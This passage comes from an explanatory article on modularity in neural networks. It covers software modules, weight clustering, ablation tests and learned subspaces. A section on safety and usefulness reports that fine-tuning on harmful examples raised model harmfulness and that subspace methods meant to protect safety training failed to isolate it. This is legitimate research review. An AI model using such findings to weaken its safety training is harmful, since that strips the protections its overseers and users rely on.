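    return price * 1.2

def total(prices):
    return sum(taxed(discounted(p)) for p in prices)
```

```
def f(a):
    b = 0
    for c in a:
        b += c * 1.08 if c > 50 else c * 1.2
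    return b
```

For items costing 100 and 10, both programs return 120. If the tax rises to 25%, a programmer only has to change 1.2 to 1.25 in the first program's function `taxed`. In the second program, both multipliers have to change, and to find the new value of the first one, 1.125, the programmer has to work out that 1.08 was 0.9 × 1.2. Better variable names would make the second program easier to read, but the discount and the tax would still be combined in one number.

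The 2023 post that made both claims about networks also used minified JavaScript to argue that translating a network's weights into code would not be enough to make the network understandable. Web developers minify code by stripping out spacing and shortening names so that pages load faster. The result is still text in a programming language, but it is hard to read.

### Hiding decisions behind interfaces

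*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program reads lines of text and lists every rotation of every line in alphabetical order. A rotation moves the first word to the end, so "red blue green" becomes "blue green red".

The first design has one module for each step: reading, rotating, sorting and printing. The modules share tables in the computer's memory, so each module's code depends on the format of those tables. In the second design, a single module stores the lines. Other modules can access the text only by calling the storage module's functions, for example to ask for the third character of the second word in line 5. To pack the characters into memory differently, the programmers have to change every module in the first design but only the storage module in the second.

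Parnas called the principle behind the second design "information hiding". Each module contains a design decision that is likely to change, and its interface (the set of functions that other modules may call) reveals as little as possible about that decision. In the shopping program, `taxed` hides the tax rate. Parnas also judged the second design easier to understand, because in the first one a reader can't make sense of the printing module without knowing how the other modules build their tables.

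The two designs could still produce identical machine code. As Parnas explained, the runnable version of a program only has to run, while people use other versions to understand and change it. The modules may exist only in those other versions.

A trained network exists only in runnable form. Looking for its modules means looking for a modular description that would produce the same computation, and there may be several such descriptions or none.

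### Coupling, cohesion and near-decomposability

Software engineers judge a division into modules by its coupling and cohesion. Coupling is how much modules depend on one another, and cohesion is how closely the contents of a module belong together. Good designs have low coupling and high cohesion. The functions `discounted` and `taxed` have low coupling because only a price passes between them. Moving the tax calculation into a function that also prints receipts would reduce cohesion.

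Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, expressed a similar idea mathematically. They studied systems that change over time and used a matrix to describe how the variables interact. A system is nearly decomposable if the large entries of this matrix all lie in blocks along the diagonal and the entries outside the blocks are close to zero. The block-diagonal matrix B in the first section is fully decomposable, and replacing its zeros with 0.01 would make it nearly decomposable.

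Their example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Within hours, all the cubicles in a room reach about the same temperature, almost regardless of what happens in other rooms. The rooms even out over several days, but by then each room affects the others through a single shared temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict the changes.

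In a network, layers take the place of time. If 2% of the signal in a group of neurons leaked into other groups at every layer, about 45% would remain in the original group after 40 layers. Links that are negligible in one layer can therefore matter in a deep network, which is one way the weak connections Steiner described could add up.

### A transformer compared with a program

| Well-organised software | Transformer |
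|---|---|
| Programmers choose parts to suit the job | Designers fix the parts, such as attention heads and MLP layers, before training determines what they do |
| Each part has a declared interface | Parts communicate through a shared residual stream |
| Names and comments explain what each part is for | Parts have only positions, such as "layer 12, head 7" |
| People maintain the code, so tangles cost them time | Every training step can adjust all the weights at once, whether or not they are tangled |

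A network's layers, which are fixed by its design, are modular only in a limited sense. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) points out that designers can configure each layer separately, but that the neurons within a layer aren't directly linked. A layer therefore can't be a module in the sense of a group with strong internal links, and it usually has no single job that a person could name.

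The architecture may still influence where related functions end up. *Branch Specialization* describes vision networks with some layers split into parallel branches. Neurons with related functions tended to gather in the same branch. The article also gives evidence that similar groupings exist in networks without branches.

The residual stream works much like a program's global variables, which any part of the program can read or change. Programmers try to limit global variables because they make it hard to tell which parts depend on which. The shared tables in Parnas's first design had the same drawback. If training changed the direction an early layer uses to record that a noun is plural, every later component that uses this information would have to change too.

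In practice, an attention head may read from only a small subspace of the residual stream. This subspace would then act as an interface, but it isn't declared anywhere, so researchers have to find it by experiment. Nothing stops other components from reading or overwriting the same directions.

### Networks as configured chips

A programmable chip may be a closer comparison than source code. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Zach Furman, who argues that deep learning is a form of program synthesis, compares a network's architecture to the grid and its learned weights to the configuration. All configurations of a chip have the same number of bits, but the resulting circuits vary greatly in complexity, since some leave components unused or contain redundant paths. Similarly, two networks with the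 same number of parameters can perform computations of very different complexity.

Furman distinguishes a network's parameters from its "effective program", and the effective program from the function it computes. The two shopping programs compute the same function, so the function alone doesn't show whether a program has modules. The parameters don't show this directly either, just as a chip's configuration bits don't directly show its circuit diagram. If a network has modules, they belong to the effective program. Furman concedes that how to make this term precise is "not obvious at all".

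The comparison is also limited because an engineer who configures a chip normally starts from a written design and can go back to it, while training produces a configuration without one.

### Cutting classifiers into reusable modules

Some software engineers have tried to create modules from networks that are already trained. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, used 16 small classifiers with one to four hidden layers of 49 units each. Each classifier sorted images into ten classes of digits, letters, clothes or Japanese characters. They turned every classifier into ten modules, one for each class:

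1. Run images of one class through a copy of the network, and remove links to and from the units that these images leave inactive.
2. Restore some of the links that images of other classes use. Without these, the module would assign every image to its own class.
3. Merge the outputs for the other nine classes into one, so that the module gives only a yes or a no.

To classify a new image, they ran all ten modules and chose the class whose module output "yes". If several modules or none did, they chose the class with the highest probability.

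Nine of the 16 recombined classifiers were at least as accurate as the originals, and average accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. But two of the digit classifiers lost 1.6 and 2.1 points, and one letter classifier gained 3.5.

The modules also overlapped a lot. Each classifier's average Jaccard index was between 0.40 and 0.75, where 0 means two modules share nothing and 1 means they are identical. Pan and Rajan had also tried a version of step 2 that usually produced much less overlap. In 14 of the 16 classifiers, it reduced the index to 0.14 or less, and the recombined modules were then only 10% to 23% accurate, where guessing gives 10%. In the other two, the index stayed around 0.5 and accuracy was 84% and 96%. Pan and Rajan think accuracy was low in the 14 because the low-overlap modules had lost the links needed to reject other classes.

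These modules are therefore trimmed copies of the network rather than separate pieces of it. In the classifiers that lost no accuracy, about a third of the links in a module were inactive, so ten such modules together have more than six times as many active links as a fully connected original network.

These modules can still be useful. Pan and Rajan combined modules into new classifiers without further training, and on average these were about as accurate as classifiers trained from scratch. The method worked worst when the classes looked alike. A classifier built from the T-shirt and shirt modules was 52.4% accurate, barely better than guessing, while one trained from scratch was 84.7% accurate.

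Later work extended the approach to other architectures. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) found that decomposition reduced performance somewhat in every case it tested. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022), which included translation networks, reported a very small loss.

These studies judged a decomposition mainly by its accuracy on test data. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) consider this standard too weak. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different ones. Lee and colleagues focus on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input switches the predicted class. They define a network as decomposable if the recombined modules nearly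 always agree with it on such inputs, the modules overlap by less than a set amount, and each module is substantially smaller than the network. The last two conditions rule out using complete copies of the network as modules.

In their experiments, transformers that classify text largely met this standard, while image classifiers often failed it. This is encouraging for language networks, but it covers only classification. A model that writes text chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and we would learn little about how it handles grammar or arithmetic by finding a separate module for each token.

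### Measuring the links between groups

Pan and Rajan decided in advance that there should be one module per class. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) instead look for groups that already exist in the weights. They treat a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight connecting them. A network is clusterable if its neurons divide into groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups.

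To score a division, they use the normalised cut:

```
normalised cut = sum over all groups of   W(group, rest) / vol(group)
```

Here W(group, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave the group. The volume, vol(group), adds up the strengths of all the links at each neuron in the group, so it counts internal links twice, once from each end. Suppose a network divides into two groups, each with internal links of total strength 10, and the links between them have a total strength of 2. Each group's volume is 2 × 10 + 2 = 22, and the normalised cut is 2/22 + 2/22, or about 0.18. If the links between the groups had a total strength of 10, the normalised cut would be 10/30 + 10/30, or about 0.67.

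The score divided by the number of groups is the probability that a link leads out of a group, if we pick the group at random and then pick one of its link ends with a probability proportional to the link's strength. In the first example, this probability is 0.18/2, or 9%.

Without dividing by the volume, the lowest score would often come from splitting off a single weakly connected neuron. A lone neuron has no internal links, so it adds 1 to the normalised cut however weak its links to other neurons are.

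Finding the division with the lowest score is computationally infeasible for large graphs, so the team approximated it with spectral clustering. This method assigns coordinates to each neuron using eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links. Strongly linked neurons tend to get similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm then groups nearby neurons.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

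A score means little without a null model, because random weights also contain some clusters. The first version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, compared each trained network with 320 copies whose weights were randomly shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights and the number of zeros but destroys their arrangement.

The networks were fully connected, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) or photographs converted to greyscale (CIFAR-10). After ordinary training, the team continued training while pruning 90% of the weights, reasoning that pressure to use fewer connections may explain why biological systems are modular. Some networks were also trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The team then divided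 each network into four clusters. The table shows the average scores converted into the probability that a link leaves its cluster.

| Data | Dropout | Networks more clustered than all 320 shuffles | Links leaving a cluster, trained | Links leaving a cluster, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | no | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| Digits | yes | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Clothes | no | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
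| Clothes | yes | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| Photographs | no | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
| Photographs | yes | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

Without dropout, all the clothes networks and about two thirds of the digit networks were more clustered than every one of their shuffled copies. Only one of the ten photograph networks was more clustered than all of its copies, and five were less clustered than all of theirs.

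Even the clear results are small in absolute terms. In the most clustered condition, the chance that a link leaves its cluster is 43%, compared with 9% in the example with two groups. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic". Beating all 320 shuffles shows that the arrangement of the weights isn't random, but it doesn't show that anyone could study one cluster and ignore the others.

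The result also depends on the number of clusters. With seven clusters, all ten digit networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than every shuffled version of themselves, but with two, none of the digit or clothes networks were.

To test whether training on any data produces clusters, the team also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. Networks that could not learn the labels were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images and no dropout, the networks memorised the labels, and all ten were more clustered than all of their shuffled copies. Their average score matched that of the clothes networks trained without dropout. Clustering therefore seems to accompany learning, but it can't be evidence that a network has found sensible sub-tasks, because random labels don't contain any.

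*Clusterability in Neural Networks* extended the work to convolutional networks, treating each channel as a node, and divided most networks into 12 clusters. Mid-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 were mostly no more clustered than their shuffled copies, unless training included both dropout and pruning. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. One of them, Inception-V3, was also quite clustered in absolute terms, which Filan and colleagues think is probably due to its modular architecture.

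They also designed a task that should reward separate processing. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the label was the last digit of their sum. A network could handle the two halves separately and combine the results at the end. In a control task, both halves showed the same digit, which was also the label. Networks trained on the sums were more clustered than the control networks relative to their own shuffles, but not in absolute score, so the measure only partly detected the expected structure.

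All these networks classify images. The results don't show how clustered the weights of a language model would be.

### Whether the clusters matter

Strong internal links don't guarantee that a cluster does an identifiable job. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested clusters for importance and coherence. A cluster is important if removing it lowers accuracy a lot, and coherent if its neurons respond to related things. They compared the part of each cluster in a single layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

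Highly important clusters were more common than chance would predict, but the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group. In VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, the average score for clusters based on weights corresponded to about 50% more damage than random groups caused. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, it corresponded to only about half as much damage as random groups caused. Clustering can therefore identify a few groups worth studying, while most of the others are unremarkable.

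To measure coherence, Hod and colleagues generated an image that activated all the neurons in a cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate the whole cluster, the neurons in that cluster probably detect related features. In two networks trained on ImageNet, clusters scored the equivalent of 9% to 22% higher than random groups.

However, the clusters did not correspond to classes. Removing a cluster often affected the ten or more classes more evenly than removing a random group did. If these networks have natural divisions, they probably differ from the division by class that Pan and Rajan imposed, with one module for the digit 3 and another for the digit 7. Pan and Rajan's modules may work well for reuse, but they don't show how the original network organises its computation.

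Clustering by correlated activations gave broadly similar results to clustering by weights. Hod and colleagues recommend both as ways to screen a network for groups worth examining, since neither method identifies what a group does or how it relates to other groups. The next section covers more direct tests, which remove parts of a network to see which abilities it loses.

### When neurons are the wrong units

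All these clustering methods treat neurons or channels as the units of a module. If a network's computation is organised along directions that cut across neurons, they can miss modules altogether. Suppose a small network receives two unrelated numbers, p and q, and has to pass both on unchanged. Its two hidden units have no ReLU, and store the sum and the difference:

```
h₁ = p + q          first output  = ½h₁ + ½h₂ = p
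h₂ = p − q          second output = ½h₁ − ½h₂ = q
```

The network contains two independent channels, since changing p never affects the second output. But every input and output has equally strong links to both hidden units. The best division into two groups has a normalised cut of 1, so half the link strength in each group leads out of it. If we used the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) as nodes instead of the hidden units, the links between the channels would disappear and the normalised cut would be 0.

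A ReLU on each hidden unit would break this particular arrangement, but a transformer's residual stream has no ReLU of its own, so this kind of mixing is possible there. Superposition is also a problem for spectral clustering, which puts each neuron in exactly one group, even though a neuron that helps represent several features may belong to several modules.

Clustering can also find boundaries that aren't there, because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its link strengths but not the network's outputs. Suppose a neuron has one incoming link of strength 1 from its own group and one outgoing link of strength 1 to another group, so half its link strength leaves the group. Multiplying its bias and incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives links of strength 10 and 0.1, so only about 1% leaves and the neuron appears almost isolated from the other group. Comparing the network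 with shuffled copies doesn't fix this, because shuffling destroys the pattern that rescaling created.

Grouping neurons by what they do avoids relying on the size of the weights. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) look for clusters of units with similar functions, which requires deciding what makes two units similar. They call defining and measuring modularity an open problem. Their method still starts from individual units, so it doesn't remove the difficulty with mixed directions.

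The comparison with software is more useful as a standard for what modules should make possible than as a guide to where they are. In a modular program, someone can change the tax rate without touching the discount, and can check one calculation without reading the other. For a network, the equivalent would be changing or removing one ability without affecting the others, whichever neurons or directions that involves. The comparison misleads people if it makes them expect modules to coincide with the easiest parts to identify, such as neurons, layers or attention heads. Even in ordinary programs, Parnas found that the obvious division into processing steps was the worse one.

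## Modules as functions that can be removed separately

If a network has separate parts for two abilities, it should be possible to remove either ability and keep the other. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Damage to one region impairs one function and spares the other, while damage to a second region does the reverse. By this test, two functions belong to different modules if each can be ablated without much harm to the other.

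### Why one dissociation is not enough

Suppose that removing part 1 of a network harms performance on task A but not on task B. The table shows two possible results of removing part 2 instead.

| Removed | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| Part 1 | 60% | 93% |
| Part 2, if the tasks use separate parts | 94% | 58% |
| Part 2, if A is simply the more fragile task | 62% | 92% |

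We can't determine which case applies from the second row alone. Both tasks may depend on the whole network, with A needing more precision, so that any damage harms A first.

*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) removed single units from a network that repeats words. Removing some units caused more errors on made-up words than on real ones, but no matching set of units had the opposite effect. Removing one unit raised the error rate to as much as 80% on both kinds of word.

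Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn the test into a number, the double dissociation index:

```
index = (smaller intended drop) − (larger unintended drop),   or 0 if this is negative
```

If the tasks use separate parts, the intended drops in the table are 35 and 37 points and the unintended ones are 2 and 1, so the index is 0.33. If A is merely fragile, the intended drops are 35 and 3 and the unintended ones are 2 and 33, so the index is 0.

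*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated parts of language models to compare the damage to comprehension and production. Its index treats a point of accuracy on one task as equivalent to a point on the other, which isn't always reasonable. The paper withdrew the index for individual parts because the data did not determine the relative scale of the two scores.

### Learning which weights a task needs

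In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules among individual weights. They froze a trained network, chose a task, and trained a mask that keeps some weights and deletes the others. Each weight starts with a 90% probability of being kept. Training adjusts these probabilities to preserve performance on the task, while a penalty pushes them down for weights the task doesn't need. The mask can't rescale weights, because that might create a function the network didn't have. Inverting the finished mask deletes the weights the task needs and keeps the rest.

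They distinguished two properties of a good modular design. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses weights if it performs a function with the same weights wherever that function is needed.

One test of specialisation used networks that either add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between, so there was some specialisation.

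To test reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They then used inverted masks to remove the weights for one sum at a time.

| Weights removed | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Those for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

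By the formula above, the index is 0.71 for the feedforward network and 0.97 for the LSTM. These are strong double dissociations, but both functions are addition, which each network had learned twice. A double dissociation therefore shows that two abilities can be removed separately, but not that the network divides its computation efficiently.

Networks also failed to reuse weights across tasks. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. Relearning the first layer would have been enough for each new task, but the network shared few weights between tasks in its later layers until it had no unused weights left.

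Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then trained a mask on examples that included "jump" alone but not in combination with other words. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, so the full networks had been using extra weights for them, even though these combinations follow the same rules as the others. Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks have difficulty routing data from different sources to one shared part without transforming it.

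They did find specialised weights in image classifiers. Deleting the weights that only one class needed sharply reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected the others. Hod and colleagues had found no match between classes and clusters of neurons, so the weights specialised for a class need not form a cluster.

### Structural and functional separation

Béna and Goodman (2021) point out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that masks can find subnetworks that perform well even in a network with random weights. They therefore used masks alongside two other measures to study how much structural separation is needed for functional separation.

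One network has two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each, and each half receives one handwritten digit. The network should output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half can specialise in its own digit, because it only has to pass on whether that digit is odd or even, which takes one bit.

Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that the network actually has. They measured structural modularity by comparing the number of connections inside the halves with the number expected by chance, which here gives

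```
Q = ½ (1 − p) / (1 + p)
```

Q is 0 if every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 if the halves are disconnected. Three measures of functional specialisation compared how each half handled the two digits. The first was the half's accuracy at naming each digit after only its final layer was retrained. The second was the share of weights that a mask for each digit selected from that half. The third was how similar the half's activations stayed when one digit was held fixed and the other changed.

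All three measures rose with Q, but the first and third began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where the network has fewer than about 100 (1%) of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The mask measure rose substantially only when Q exceeded about 0.4, where the network has less than about 11% of the possible connections. At a Q of 0.35, or about 18% of the possible connections, there was little or no specialisation.

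A network can thus have clearly separate groups of neurons without separate functions, so neuron clusters alone are not enough to infer functions. Béna and Goodman note that a single bit of communication could explain why the thresholds had to be so extreme, so the exact values may not carry over to other tasks.

### Three levels of modularity

Functions can also be separate when the neurons are mixed, as in the earlier network whose two hidden units stored the sum and the difference of two numbers. To look for modules of this kind, Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activation vector h by an invertible matrix T and split the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else:

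```
z = T h = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)
```

To remove function A, they set its block to zero and transform back:

```
h without A = T⁻¹ (0, z_B, z_rest)
```

The level of modularity depends on which matrices are allowed.

| Level | Allowed matrices | Where the two functions sit |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Those that only reorder coordinates | In different neurons |
| Orthogonal | Rotations, for which TᵀT = I | In perpendicular subspaces |
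| Invertible | Any invertible matrix with a limited condition number | In subspaces that may meet at any angle |

The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, so limiting it restricts how unevenly T can stretch the space. The levels are nested, so any separation possible at one level is also possible at the next.

In the sum-and-difference network, a rotation is enough to give each of the two numbers, u and v, its own coordinate. If the hidden units instead stored u and u + v, no rotation would do this, but subtracting the first activation from the second would.

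Saha and colleagues used two methods to learn T. For recurrent networks with known tasks, they trained a linear readout from each block to produce the correct output for its task:

```
loss = error(f_A(z_A), y_A) + error(f_B(z_B), y_B) + constraint on T
```

Here f_A and f_B are the readouts, and y_A and y_B are the correct outputs. This requires each block to contain enough information for its own task, but doesn't directly penalise it for containing information about the other task.

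For vision and language models, they used pairs of inputs that share one property but not the other, such as two paintings of the same scene in different styles. The loss for each block is

```
L_A = − average of log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x, x⁻)/τ) ]
```

The function s measures how similar two inputs are within block A, x⁺ shares property A with x, the inputs x⁻ are the comparison examples, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Training therefore moves inputs that share a property closer together in that property's block.

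### Recurrent networks

For their main ablation experiment, Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 tasks at once. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. These two tasks share no obvious steps. One version of the network used softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, and another used tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

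| How the network was divided | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, even a learned reordering of the units reached only 0.08. The units show almost no modular structure, but rotated subspaces show a clear double dissociation. Part of the rise from level to level comes from the method itself, because each search started from the result of a more restricted one and kept the version that did best on a related score.

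A second experiment used ten tanh networks that saw motion and colour together and had to judge whichever one a cue specified. Neither single units nor rotations separated the two judgments, but invertible matrices did:

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

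Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so removing the motion subspace almost eliminated the ability to judge motion. The last row shows that both judgments also depend on something outside the two subspaces, so the modules share some components.

Each subspace needed about 15 dimensions for a good separation. Removing single directions that predicted motion and colour well made almost no difference, which is another case of a network not depending on information that a probe could read.

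### Images and language

For images, Saha and colleagues combined photographs with painting styles and tested whether content and style occupy separate subspaces. Each of the 10,000 test images shares its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. For each image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. Style selectivity is the share of same-style neighbours in the style subspace divided by the corresponding share in the content subspace. Content selectivity is the same ratio for content, with the subspaces swapped. A value of 1 on either measure means no separation.

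These are the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer:

| Level | Style selectivity | Content selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other image networks showed the same pattern. ResNets were the exception, with style selectivity of at most about 1.25 even at the invertible level.

For language, the two properties were grammatical structure and meaning. The score is the intended subspace's advantage in accuracy at finding a matching sentence, divided by its own accuracy. In Pythia-410M, the score for grammar was 0.33 with permutations, 0.85 with rotations and 0.94 with invertible matrices. The scores for meaning were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66, respectively. The paper's text attributes these figures to GPT-2 XL, but the table's caption and a fuller table in the appendix both give Pythia-410M.

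The vision and language results are weaker evidence of modularity than those from recurrent networks. The abstract describes them as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments tested only retrieval. The results show that content and style can be read from different subspaces, but not that the network could still use one subspace if the other were removed. Saha and colleagues call behavioural tests the natural next step.

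### Whether the transformation creates the separation

A flexible enough matrix could make almost any two functions look separate. Suppose a later step computes task A from one direction in a layer and task B from another. Unless the directions are parallel, some invertible matrix gives each its own coordinate. Even if their cosine is 0.99, a matrix with a condition number of about 14 can do this, and some of the matrices that Saha and colleagues learned for images had condition numbers of around 10,000. A rotation can't change the angle between directions, so separation at the orthogonal level is more informative.

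Saha and colleagues ran several controls:

- In the motion and colour networks, learned matrices gave an average index of 0.26. Random matrices with the same singular values gave 0.0009, and matrices trained on shuffled answers gave 0.01.
- With shuffled content and style labels, selectivity in Swin-Base stayed close to 1.
- The method failed on tasks that overlap. For comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, the best index at the invertible level was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0 in tanh networks.
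- It also failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, which the content determines.

The first two controls make it unlikely that the matrices fit noise. They don't resolve the objection about parallel directions, since a random matrix would miss the two directions and shuffled answers would leave no directions to find. The overlapping tasks are a better test, because the same flexible method was applied to real tasks and still found no separation.

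This objection is also weaker against the recurrent results than against the others, because Saha and colleagues removed the subspace at every time step and the network had to keep computing the other task from the altered activations. The image results lack a control with an untrained network, which matters because Alain and Bengio's probes could identify digits from random layers.

### Specialised neurons in large language models

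Single neurons can be enough to separate broader abilities. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They used pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and scored each MLP neuron by

```
(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient
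```

The gradient measures how strongly a neuron affects the answer. For each task, the researchers replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons with those from the alternative prompts, then tested the model on the other tasks.

| Source of the neurons | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
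| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average drop was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 20 of the 46 tasks and about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers that average to about 19%. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as the same sums written in digits and in words. Still, the drop was larger within domains than across them for every domain and every model.

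Han and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that grammar and meaning share neurons, because they count grammar and word meaning as one domain, language, and compare it with reasoning about numbers, objects and people. These broad domains may use separate neurons even if functions within each domain share them.

### Safety and usefulness

Some methods for keeping a language model safe during fine-tuning assume that safety has its own subspace, which can be protected while the rest of the model changes. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

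They subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the change. They then fine-tuned the safe model on either useful mathematics problems or harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update along those directions. As a control, they kept the part along the same number of directions chosen at random from the same decomposition.

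If the top directions were specific to safety, they should matter more for harmful updates than for useful ones. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top quarter of directions preserved about 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the rise in harmfulness. A random quarter preserved about 21% and 20%. The top directions therefore affected behaviour more than random ones did, but they affected mathematics and harmfulness about equally.

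Ponkshe and colleagues also tried removing the top directions from updates trained on a mixture of useful and harmful examples. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Compared with removing random directions, removing the top ones reduced mathematical ability more and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

They then measured how much the main subspaces of different updates overlap, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The updates from safety training and harmful fine-tuning were never the pair that overlapped most, although they should be if both act on a safety subspace. The activation subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for mathematics prompts.

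This is good evidence against the particular subspaces that such protective methods use, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. The study took its candidate subspaces from the largest directions of change rather than searching, as Saha and colleagues did, for the matrix that best separates the two functions. Its tests could therefore have missed a small subspace with little variance.

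Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions in activations can strongly affect whether a given model refuses a request. They object to the additional assumption that these directions affect nothing else and stay the same when the model is trained further.

### Which functions separate

| Functions | Network | Least flexible level that separates them | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of addition | Small feedforward networks and LSTMs | Single weights | Ablation |
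| Two unrelated tasks | Softplus recurrent network | Single neurons | Ablation |
| The same two tasks | Tanh recurrent network | Orthogonal | Ablation |
| Motion and colour judgments | Tanh recurrent networks | Invertible | Ablation |
| A comparison with and without a delay | Recurrent networks | None found | Ablation |
| Language and three kinds of reasoning | Large language models | Single neurons | Ablation |
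| Content and style | Most image networks tested, except ResNets | Orthogonal | Retrieval |
| Grammar and meaning | Small language models | Orthogonal | Retrieval |
| Safety and usefulness | Five language models | None found | Projection and overlap |

Functions separate most easily when they share few steps, and the activation function can determine whether the separation is visible in single neurons. Anyone claiming that a network is or isn't modular therefore needs to specify which functions they mean and at what level, such as single neurons.

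### What ablation can distort

Ablation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose a neuron's activation h is always between 4 and 6 on real inputs, and a later unit computes ReLU(3 − h), so that unit always outputs 0. Setting h to zero makes the later unit output 3, which might ruin task B, and the neuron would then seem to carry information for B. Setting h to its average of 5 would cause no such damage, because the later unit would still output 0.

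Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that copying activations from another real input can still move a network's activations outside their natural distribution. For example, suppose the activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found that three common kinds of intervention all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

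Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect the rest of the network. But it can also activate pathways that real inputs never use, and in an experiment those pathways may produce the behaviour the researcher predicted.

In the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues set activations to zero at every time step, so the networks' activity could drift further from normal over time. This general disruption may have exaggerated the fall in motion accuracy to chance, but it can't easily explain why colour accuracy stayed at 84%. Han and colleagues got similar results whether they replaced activations with values from alternative prompts, with averages or with zeros, so the pattern is less likely to be the result of one unnatural replacement value.

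Grant and colleagues propose training the transformation with a penalty for unnatural activations. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal ones without making the intervention less accurate.

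## Splitting the weights into parts

The ablation experiments started from functions a researcher had already chosen, such as judging motion or adding two numbers. Parameter decomposition looks for modules without choosing functions first. It writes a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. If the method succeeds, someone can explain what the network does with an input by studying only those few parts.

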